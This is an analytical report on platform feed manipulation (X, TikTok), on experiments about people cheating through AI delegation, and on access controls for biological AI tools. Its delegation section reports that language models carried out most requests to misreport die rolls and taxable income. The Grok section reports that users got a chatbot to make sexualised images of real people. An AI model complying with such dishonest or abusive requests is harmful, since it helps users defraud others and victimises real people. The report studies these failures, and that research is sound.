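Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% and reposts by about 238% around that date, much more than for the other prominent accounts they studied. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views compared with Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts.

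More views without more likes would be expected if the feed had started showing posts to people who were less interested in them. However, an assassination attempt and an endorsement by Musk, the platform's owner, would also have drawn people to his account whatever the algorithm did. The same news could have affected the other accounts in the comparison, but Musk had made some of that news himself. The study covered only a small number of accounts, and its view counts came from X. Its findings are a good reason to examine X's records, but not proof that anyone changed the ranking.

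X has "categorically" denied manipulating its algorithm. The denial is also hard to test by looking at Musk's current reach, because he had 241.5 million followers by October 2026, according to AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026), up from nearly 129 million in February 2023. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accuses Musk of exploiting the platform's power to amplify political posts in order to harass European leaders, but an account of that size can do this without any help from the ranking system.

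### Can a feed change people's politics?

The best evidence on how X's feed affects political opinion comes from a field experiment published in *Nature*. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied American users in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a "For you" feed, which an algorithm filled and ordered, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did not need X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

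About a quarter of the participants, 1,206 people, had been using the chronological feed. The table compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic one.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican policy priorities chosen | 38% | 43% | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
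| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky views | 33% | 41% | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |

These are sizeable shifts for seven weeks, but the intervals are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller. Combining all the questions on policy and current events gives firmer evidence, showing a conservative shift of 0.12 standard deviations. The feed did not measurably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, and Democrats' views barely moved.

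A browser extension recorded what some participants saw. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%. This shifted the feed to the right, though liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones almost two to one.

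Participants who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because they had already followed accounts the algorithm recommended and kept seeing those accounts after turning it off. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If the followed accounts are the reason, exposing a manipulated feed will not fully undo its effects, because users will still be following the people it promoted.

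The experiment does not show whether anyone at X intended the bias. It compared feeds with and without the algorithm, and the algorithm's ordinary weights could favour one side because that side's posts attract more replies. An earlier study found that Twitter's feed favoured right-wing content after the algorithm was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The experiment also took place about a year before he endorsed Trump.

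Another experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, came closer to testing what an insider could do. Researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's feed. This changed how participants felt about the other party, even though the rest of the system stayed the same. To show that an owner had done this deliberately, an investigator would need to know who changed a ranking weight, when, and what reason they gave. The evidence on Musk's multiplier in 2023, by contrast, shows what he wanted but not whether it changed anyone's opinions.

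### Where editorial freedom ends

American law gives platform owners wide freedom over their feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company that selects and orders other people's posts is making expressive choices, much like a newspaper editor, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Few people would say that a newspaper owner who printed his own column on the front page every day was misusing the printing press. On this view, Musk may likewise keep putting his own posts first.

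Comparing a feed to a newspaper is fair when the owner's preference is open. Newspaper readers all see the same front page and know that an editor chose it. The label "For You" implies that software picked each post because this particular user would probably want it, which is untrue when a secret multiplier changes how posts are ranked.

Whether a secret multiplier counts as misuse depends on the feed's agreed purpose. The owner decides that purpose, so giving the feed a political slant isn't misuse in itself. But if he tells users, advertisers or regulators how the feed works and then secretly makes it work differently, he is departing from the purpose they accepted.

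By this standard, the TikTok employees who heated their spouses' videos clearly misused the system, because they broke their employer's rules. Heating a brand's video to win a partnership is harder to classify, because managers approved it but it was close to unlabelled advertising. Musk's multiplier looks like misuse to the extent that the company concealed it. He had complained about manipulation under Twitter's previous managers, and a current employee told Platformer that he then manipulated the platform himself. His defenders could reply that he joked publicly about the change within two days, and that it was obvious to anyone who opened the app that Monday.

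Labeling boosted posts would resolve many of these cases. Insider Intelligence asked whether TikTok could mark heated videos as it marks sponsored ones, and Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step. Companies object that spammers exploit whatever they learn about ranking. This is a good reason to keep spam-detection rules secret, but spammers would gain very little from a list of accounts with a personal multiplier.

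### What the EU can inspect

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders more power over feeds than any American law. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must explain the main factors in their ranking and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must also assess the risks their services pose to society, including to elections, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can demand internal documents and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

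A yearly audit is poorly suited to catching brief changes. If engineers set a multiplier on Monday and removed it on Friday, an auditor who arrived months later would need a complete history of changes to find it. In January 2025 the European Commission ordered X to hand over documents on recent changes to its recommender system and to preserve records of future ones. Those records could work like a police department's audit log, but X writes and stores them itself.

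Companies also have some control over what an audit covers, because they write the risk assessments. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. One of X's reports had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included the chatbot and that the European Commission should stop platforms from leaving out integrated services.

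Researchers can look for manipulation between audits if they can get data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to this obstruction. The rest was for X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate advertising archive. The decision established that platforms may not restrict research by charging high prices, and may not ban researchers from collecting public data automatically, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains.

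The Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures in July 2026. X promised free access to public data through its programming interface and faster decisions on researchers' applications, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor will check the results. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall.

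Better access to public data would make studies like the one on Musk's reach in 2024 larger and more reliable. It would not let researchers see a multiplier, because public data include only posts and the reactions to them. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study risks in the EU. A request for the history of account-specific boosts would be a good test of how far that right extends.

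### The open cases against X and TikTok

The European Commission has been investigating X since December 2023 but has still not announced a decision on how X ranks posts, and the €120 million fine did not cover ranking. In January 2026 it extended the ranking part of the investigation and opened a separate one into Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). PPC Land reports that the extended investigation also covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. The switch may make manipulation harder to find, because an investigator can read a multiplier in a line of code, but a slant that a large model has learned from its training data would show up only in tests of its output.

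The Grok case was still open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle warns that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences where the illegality is so clear, it will struggle with more contested harms. Vergnolle also notes that the US government is pressing the Commission to enforce the law less strictly. Proving that an owner secretly biased a feed would be much harder than proving that a chatbot made illegal images.

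On 5 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA because TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce its "rabbit hole" effect. The feed treats repeated viewing as interest, so someone who keeps watching videos about weight loss gets more of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok disputes the finding and could face a fine if the Commission confirms it. The case concerns the algorithm working as designed, not staff overriding it.

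In January 2025, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the alleged manipulation of X's algorithm. They later widened it to include suspected complicity in spreading child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews in April. In May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place both executives and three of Musk's companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If the executives fail to appear, the judges can place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant.

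Investigating judges can order searches and question witnesses under oath, so they are better placed than a regulator to discover who asked for a change and why. Musk calls the case politically motivated. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, argues in a book due out in September for placing Musk under formal investigation. Publishing a book about an open case was risky, because it makes his complaint easier to believe regardless of the evidence. No decision by the judges had become public by late August.

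### The new owners of TikTok's American feed

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, because legislators feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance use TikTok's feed for propaganda. A joint venture took over in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and be responsible for content moderation.

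Within days of the new owners taking over TikTok, users complained that videos critical of immigration raids were getting no views, and California's governor announced a review of whether the platform was suppressing criticism of President Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Either a technical fault or deliberate suppression could leave a video with no views, and users had no records that would show which had happened.

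The sale reduced ByteDance's control without giving the public any way to check the feed. Oracle would audit the venture's compliance with its national security terms, according to a December 2025 memo from TikTok's chief executive to staff. Oracle also owns part of the venture, which makes for a weak separation of duties. The terms deal with foreign influence, so an American owner who promoted a friend or a candidate might not breach them. Researchers in the United States have no right to the company's ranking data comparable to the one the DSA gives them in Europe.

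## Experiments on people who cheat through a machine

TikTok staff who promoted their spouses' videos only had to type in a number of views, and a welfare manager can accuse thousands more people by lowering one threshold. This ease may make people behave worse, but case studies can't show it, because nobody can rerun a case without the software. Experimenters can test this by offering some people a chance to cheat by hand and others the same chance through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this question, mostly with American adults recruited online.

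### The die-roll task

Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid the maximum of 60.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the numbers themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The rest set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second experiment, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and for those groups the table counts only the people who delegated.

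| Method | How to cheat | Honest participants | First experiment (95% confidence interval) | Second experiment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a higher number than the die showed | About 95% | 152 people (90–98%) | 205 people (93–99%) |
| Writing rules | State, for example, that the program should report a 1 as a 6 | About 75% | 142 people (67–81%) | 104 people (67–84%) |
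| Choosing training data | Pick examples with inflated reports | About 50% | 150 people (43–60%) | 103 people (37–58%) |
| Setting a goal | Move the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 153 people (8–19%) | 99 people (10–25%) |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues explain this by the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort people feel when they or others see them as dishonest. Writing "report a 1 as a 6" spells out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out how to lie and can avoid thinking about it. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who did not work on the study, said in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying damages people's self-image, but perhaps less so when they only nudge someone else towards it.

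The researchers had not expected people who wrote rules to cheat so much, since a rule is as explicit as a false report. One possible reason is that a rule-writer decides only once whether to lie, while a person reporting by hand has to decide ten times.

### How much the reports rise

The honesty rates don't show how many extra points people claimed. The average total depends on how many people cheated and by how much:

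expected total = 35 × honest share + average partial total × partial share + 60 × full share

Among people who reported in person, 5% cheated. Even if every cheater reported ten sixes, the average report would be about 36 points (35 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.05), less than 4% above the true average.

Suppose that 15% of people using the dial are honest, 40% choose maximum profit and the other 45% are split evenly among the five middle settings. Those settings produce totals from 39 to 56, averaging about 48. The expected total is then 35 × 0.15 + 48 × 0.45 + 60 × 0.40, or about 51 points, which is 45% above the honest total of 35. Paying a thousand people on these reports would overpay them by about $160 in total, compared with at most $13 if they had reported in person.

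A follow-up experiment supports this estimate. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, gave 788 people the same kind of dial and a penny per point. Those who saw the original labels earned 51 pence on average, and only 11% chose full accuracy. The replication was not independent, because two of the researchers had also worked on the *Nature* study.

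### Whether vagueness is the cause

A person who set the dial at random would count as dishonest six times out of seven (86%), close to the rate Köbis and colleagues observed. Random settings would also produce an average of about 48 points. Some of the apparent cheating may therefore have come from people who gave the dial little thought. But inattention can't explain all of it, because 31% of the people who saw the original labels in the follow-up chose maximum profit, more than twice the rate expected by chance. Some participants also described the middle settings as a deliberate compromise between honesty and money.

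Engelmann and colleagues point out that writing rules, choosing data and setting a dial differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one leads to more cheating than another. They kept only the dial and varied two things about it. Half of the participants could preview the reports each setting would produce. Separately, half saw the labels "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of labels about accuracy and profit.

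The preview didn't reduce cheating, although people used it. They looked at more than seven settings on average, compared with fewer than three without it, and they predicted their earnings more accurately. The new labels reduced cheating. The share of people who chose full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, the share who chose the maximum fell from 31% to 20%, and the average bonus dropped from 51 to 46 pence.

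These results suggest that not knowing what the machine will do is a small part of the problem. People can choose "maximize profit" without calling themselves cheats because it sounds respectable. But some may have thought they were allowed to choose it. Participants rated a high setting as more acceptable under the neutral labels, and offering a profit button in a paid experiment seems to invite people to press it. The 85% figure therefore probably overstates how many people knowingly did wrong.

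People also like to hand moral decisions to a machine when they have nothing to gain. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant chose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin supplements for seven children, or delegated the choice. Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. These results support the idea that people use machines to shed responsibility, but they don't support the link between vague instructions and dishonesty, because nobody could cheat in this task.

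### When the agent can refuse

Many people who misuse power need someone else to carry out their orders, and that person may refuse. To test this, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a die-roll task in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

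About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. Some writers only hinted at it. One told the agent to do the right thing, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Although people writing in plain language could be as vague as they liked, they asked for cheating about as often as people who wrote strict rules and far less often than people who used the dial. This also suggests that the dial's ready-made label mattered.

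The researchers repeated the exercise with a tax task. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax. After excluding suspected bots and unusable instructions, they analysed 695 writers. On average, these writers intended their human agents to declare 85% of their income and their machine agents 83%. That gap is small, but it would be worth a lot of money to a real tax office.

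Human and machine agents differed far more in their compliance than in the instructions they received. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues think the mention of tax may have made the models less likely to comply because it involves familiar rules.

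An interview in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* describes this as a weakness in tools that millions of people already use. That was true of the models tested in January 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The gap between people and machines matters even more for narrow systems. A licence-plate database has no built-in ethical limits and returns results for any plate unless somebody programs a check.

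The researchers also tested three messages meant to discourage the models from cheating. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, and the strongest was an outright ban, such as "you are not permitted to misreport income under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, all six combinations made GPT-4 mostly refuse. The three other models mostly refused only when the ban came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, milder messages at the end of the request also worked on every model except Llama.

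Köbis told Scientific American that asking users to add a ban for every possible misuse is not a scalable solution. A person who wants to cheat won't add one. The objection is weaker for a product with one purpose, because the vendor of a tax-filing tool could write the ban once and attach it to every request. But the vendor would have to want honest returns more than satisfied customers. In a further experiment, participants could choose an agent based on its past reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. An agency could likewise buy whichever software finds the most fraud without asking for false accusations.

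### What a few cents cannot show

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. The researchers bore the loss, and no participant risked a job or a criminal charge. Versions of this task predict some real misconduct, such as fare-dodging on public transport. But a welfare official who makes false accusations can see letters from the people harmed, and may gain a promotion. Higher stakes could make cheating more or less common, because they would increase both the temptation and the possible punishment.

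Human refusals are probably less common in real workplaces than in these experiments. A participant who refused to cheat lost at most 50 cents in the die-roll task and a dollar in the tax task, whereas Twitter's engineers expected to lose their jobs if they didn't fix the reach of Elon Musk's tweets. The tasks also didn't let participants collude, as Köbis and colleagues acknowledge, so the results can't show what happens when a police chief tells several officers to run the same improper search.

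Single sessions also don't show how habits change over years. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a longer process in which people choose AI agents to act for them. In the model, an AI technology that increases cooperation at first can make cooperative preferences rarer and eventually reduce demand for itself. The cause is a change in the rewards for different kinds of behaviour, whereas Köbis and colleagues emphasise a change in how cheating feels. No experiment has followed real users for long enough to compare these two effects.

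### Whether logs and warnings change behaviour

Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people cheat less when they expect an audit. The best evidence on that comes from hospitals, where staff sometimes read the records of relatives and colleagues. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees of a large medical centre whose monitoring system had caught them opening a patient's file without permission. That night, the centre emailed 219 of them to say it had identified them and that such access violated privacy, and it sent nothing to the other 225.

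Over the seven-month trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient as before. Police officers have similarly searched for the same woman's car hundreds of times. The system had recorded both groups equally well, but recording alone did not stop the unwarned employees. Behaviour changed when employees promptly received a message showing that someone had noticed.

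The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The paper says recipients were chosen at random but labels the trial non-randomised, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial covered only people whom the system had already caught, so it can't show whether the prospect of an email would deter a first offence. An employee obsessed with a former partner may be harder to deter than one curious about a colleague.

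Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, found that people were less inclined to break access rules when a system made them feel accountable, for instance by making clear that it identified them and logged what they did. The researchers asked people about imagined situations, which gives weaker evidence than the hospital's records of actual behaviour. Neither study tested what happens when an organisation names one manager as responsible for a whole system.

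### Making people state what they want

A vague control makes it harder to tell what the user intended. If an auditor finds a rule that turns every 1 into a 6, the person who wrote it can hardly claim to have meant well, but a dial set to "maximize profit" could reflect greed, carelessness or a misunderstanding. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let users claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. They also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the written-instruction experiments said they would prefer in future.

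Suppose a welfare manager wants to lower the score at which an agency investigates people for fraud. A slider labelled "increase savings" would repeat the worst feature of the experiment. The software could instead require the manager to enter, under their own name, the new threshold, an estimate of how many honest people it will flag, and a reason. Going by the preview experiment, the estimate alone probably won't change the decision. But a manager who had entered "4,900 honest claimants" could not later tell an inquiry that nobody knew honest people would be flagged.

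A more honest label might also change some decisions, although a fifth of participants chose the maximum setting even when the dial was labelled "cheating". Vendors are unlikely to add such labels on their own, so the agency or a regulator would have to ask for them.

A requirement for explicit instructions can apply only to the choices people make around a model, such as thresholds, exemptions and what happens to someone it flags, because nobody can write out the rules by which, for example, a face matcher compares two photographs. People also stop thinking about a form they fill in many times a day, as Norfolk's police did when they gave reasons for their licence-plate searches. A written justification is more likely to stay meaningful for a threshold change that a manager makes twice a year, provided someone else reads it.

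## AI tools for designing drugs and proteins: who should get access

Scientists use AI to design molecules that treat a disease without poisoning the patient, so the software has to predict which molecules are poisonous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives a similar example from vaccine research, where a tool that estimates how deadly or contagious a new virus is could also help someone design a more dangerous one. Both tools need information about harm to avoid it, so developers can't delete that information without making the tools worse at their intended job.

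A police force or welfare agency runs its system centrally, so outsiders can at least ask to see the logs, but a scientific model is often a file that anyone can download. Anyone who downloads it becomes its deployer and operator, and can use it without anyone else seeing their requests. The main decision about control is therefore who gets a copy, and the developer makes it before most users have heard of the tool.

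### The MegaSyn exercise

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020, a Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers later wrote, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

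Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tested the idea on MegaSyn, the company's own drug-discovery model. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. The team made none of them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line by running the program at all, and chose not to narrow down the results. They and their colleagues published an account in 2022 to warn their field.

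Collaborations Pharmaceuticals owned the software and ran it to inform an arms-control meeting, so the exercise was not misuse in the sense used here. But very little would have prevented misuse. The company was the developer, deployer and operator, so nobody outside it had to approve the run. The researchers stopped because they felt uncomfortable, and a less scrupulous team could have carried on.

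Their paper recommended that developers offer such models through a hosted service, which would restrict outsiders but not the developer's own staff. It also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone who develops toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. The hotline would be more useful against an insider, if a colleague notices and is willing to call.

### How far a design is from a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. MegaSyn's results were predictions, and nobody tested how many of the molecules were toxic. Anyone who wanted to use one would still have to make and deliver it. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology would readily help to build a weapon.

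Other sceptics reached a similar view of biological tools. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), whose authors include Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, reviewed the existing studies and found them to be at an early stage and often speculative. It concluded that the models of the time did not appear to pose an immediate risk. This is weak evidence about today's tools, because the paper is two years old and its finding partly reflected the poor quality of the studies.

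In reply to the objection about MegaSyn, Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said that producing many candidates quickly could still speed up the making of a weapon. Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, arguing that AI tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed for design or manufacture. If so, the physical obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on remain but are shrinking.

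Both sides can accept that a design is harmless until somebody produces it, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in the design rather than the production. An amateur without a laboratory gains little from a list of molecules, while a government weapons programme could probably train its own model. Access controls are therefore likely to matter most for trained scientists who have a laboratory but not a state's resources. They are hard to screen out because their credentials look like those of legitimate users.

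*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a period of steady refinement in AI tools for biology. It reports that large biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, and that tools built for one task still outperformed them at that task. A rule aimed only at the largest models could therefore miss the best tool for a particular job.

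### What the surveys found

Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for their 2025 Global Risk Index. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated version of the index, in which summaries will be public but only trusted government users will see detailed assessments. A public ranking of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them.

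Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers far more tools in less depth. It catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities.

| Feature | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Public code for running the model | 58% |
| Public training data | 46% |
| Public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | 23% |
| Available only through a hosted service | 3.8% |
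| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |

More than half of the models with safeguards are large general-purpose language models. Among the others, only 1.4% have any.

Many of the models in these figures perform tasks such as predicting whether two proteins will bind, and probably need no safeguard. The share of high-risk tools without safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI's totals don't include it. Epoch AI used language models to read the papers, then checked by hand the entries that reported safeguards. This removes false claims of safeguards but could miss safeguards left out of a paper. The survey doesn't cover whether any safeguard works.

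Sentinel Bio funded both this survey and Carter and Butchello's framework. It also funds efforts to tighten biosecurity, so it has a view on who should get access to these tools. However, Epoch AI publishes its method and most of its data.

### Five ways to control access

A developer can publish everything about a model, withhold parts of it, or keep the model on its own servers. An outside body can decide who sees sensitive material, and the companies that make DNA can check what people order.

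| Arrangement | Who decides | Cost to legitimate researchers | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The developer, once | None beyond the skill and computers needed to run the model | No |
| Withholding some training data | The developer, before training | Weaker results on the subjects left out | Not once the weights are public |
| Hosted access with identity checks | The developer or a hosting platform, user by user | Registration, possible delays, less privacy and less freedom to alter the model | Yes |
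| Tiered access through an outside body | An expert committee, request by request | An application, a wait and a signed agreement | For new applicants, but not for copies already handed over |
| Checks at DNA synthesis companies | The supplier, order by order | Identity checks, and paperwork for flagged orders | Yes, because new rules apply to every later order |

*Open release* means publishing the code, training data and weights. Users can then change the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see who breaks it. Carter and Butchello warn that some version of the model will probably always be available. Flock, by contrast, runs its service itself, so it could change what police officers type into its search box.

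A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish it a year later if it proves harmless, but it can't take back a published model. This favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a tool is. It is a poor reason to hold back a tool that experts have good grounds to consider safe, since delay also harms patients.

Some developers release a model but withhold data about dangerous organisms from its training. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. This makes the models less useful to scientists who study those organisms for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. The protection is also weak once the weights are public, because further training can restore the missing ability, as Epoch AI notes. Withholding data works better when the developer also keeps control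 of the model.

With *hosted access*, users send requests to a model on someone else's computer and receive only the results. The host can check who users are, refuse some requests, record the rest and close accounts. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. It presumably does this for commercial reasons as well as to prevent misuse.

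Carter and Butchello propose stricter checks on users for more dangerous tools. They sort tools into four risk levels and would ask for less proof from people who use a hosted version than from those who want the whole model.

| Risk level | To download the whole model | To use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | No checks | No checks |
| 2 (low) | A link to a suitable institution or group | No checks |
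| 3 (medium) | Confirmed identity, scientific standing and a reason | A link to a suitable institution or group |
| 4 (high) | The same, plus a specific project that needs the tool | Confirmed identity, scientific standing and a reason |

These checks take staff time. A university laboratory that spent two hours on each of 500 applicants a year for a level 3 model would need 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job, which a research grant is unlikely to cover. One small organisation that Carter and Butchello interviewed also expected to need lawyers for its user agreements and export rules. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, since many academic groups could not keep such a system running when staff leave.

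Checks on applicants can also reject honest people by mistake. Suppose 10,000 people apply and two of them intend harm. A check that stops one of the two but wrongly rejects 3% of everyone else would turn away about 300 honest researchers. That would be absurd for a tool with little potential for harm, but it might be reasonable for one that could help start an epidemic.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They accept that restrictions may reduce good uses more than bad ones, but consider limits justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough, and the dangerous capability can be targeted. Few of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey are likely to meet all three conditions.

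Access checks would wrongly reject some groups of honest users more often than others. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour scientists at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. A hosted service can also help scientists at newer or poorer institutions by supplying the computers and simplifying the software, so its overall effect on fairness depends on how strict the checks are.

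Hosting also gives the host's own staff a new opportunity for misuse. A company that runs a popular drug-design service could see which diseases its competitors are working on. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation. A host therefore needs controls on its employees, such as logs that someone else reads, as well as on its users.

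### An outside committee for sensitive data

The best-known case of *tiered access* through an outside body is a biosecurity study. Microsoft researchers and their partners tested how well DNA companies' screening software handles AI-designed proteins, and found weaknesses. They worked confidentially with the companies on fixes before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. Some of the data and code could still have helped people evade the checks, but other scientists needed them to test the findings.

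Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a compromise in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, manages access to the material, which is sorted into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The scheme allows material to be declassified when the danger passes, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

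This arrangement separates duties, because the researchers who did the work don't choose who may check it. Microsoft and its partners gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. IBBIS therefore doesn't have to raise money each year, but it now has a financial tie to the people whose work it guards. The committee's judgement is harder to assess from outside. Publishing how many requests it accepts and refuses, and how long it takes, would help without revealing anything dangerous.

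Once an approved scientist has received a file, IBBIS can enforce the agreement but can't be sure of getting every copy back. The scheme also covers only a small body of data with a limited audience, and a committee would find it much harder to review every request for a popular protein-design model.

### The case for open science

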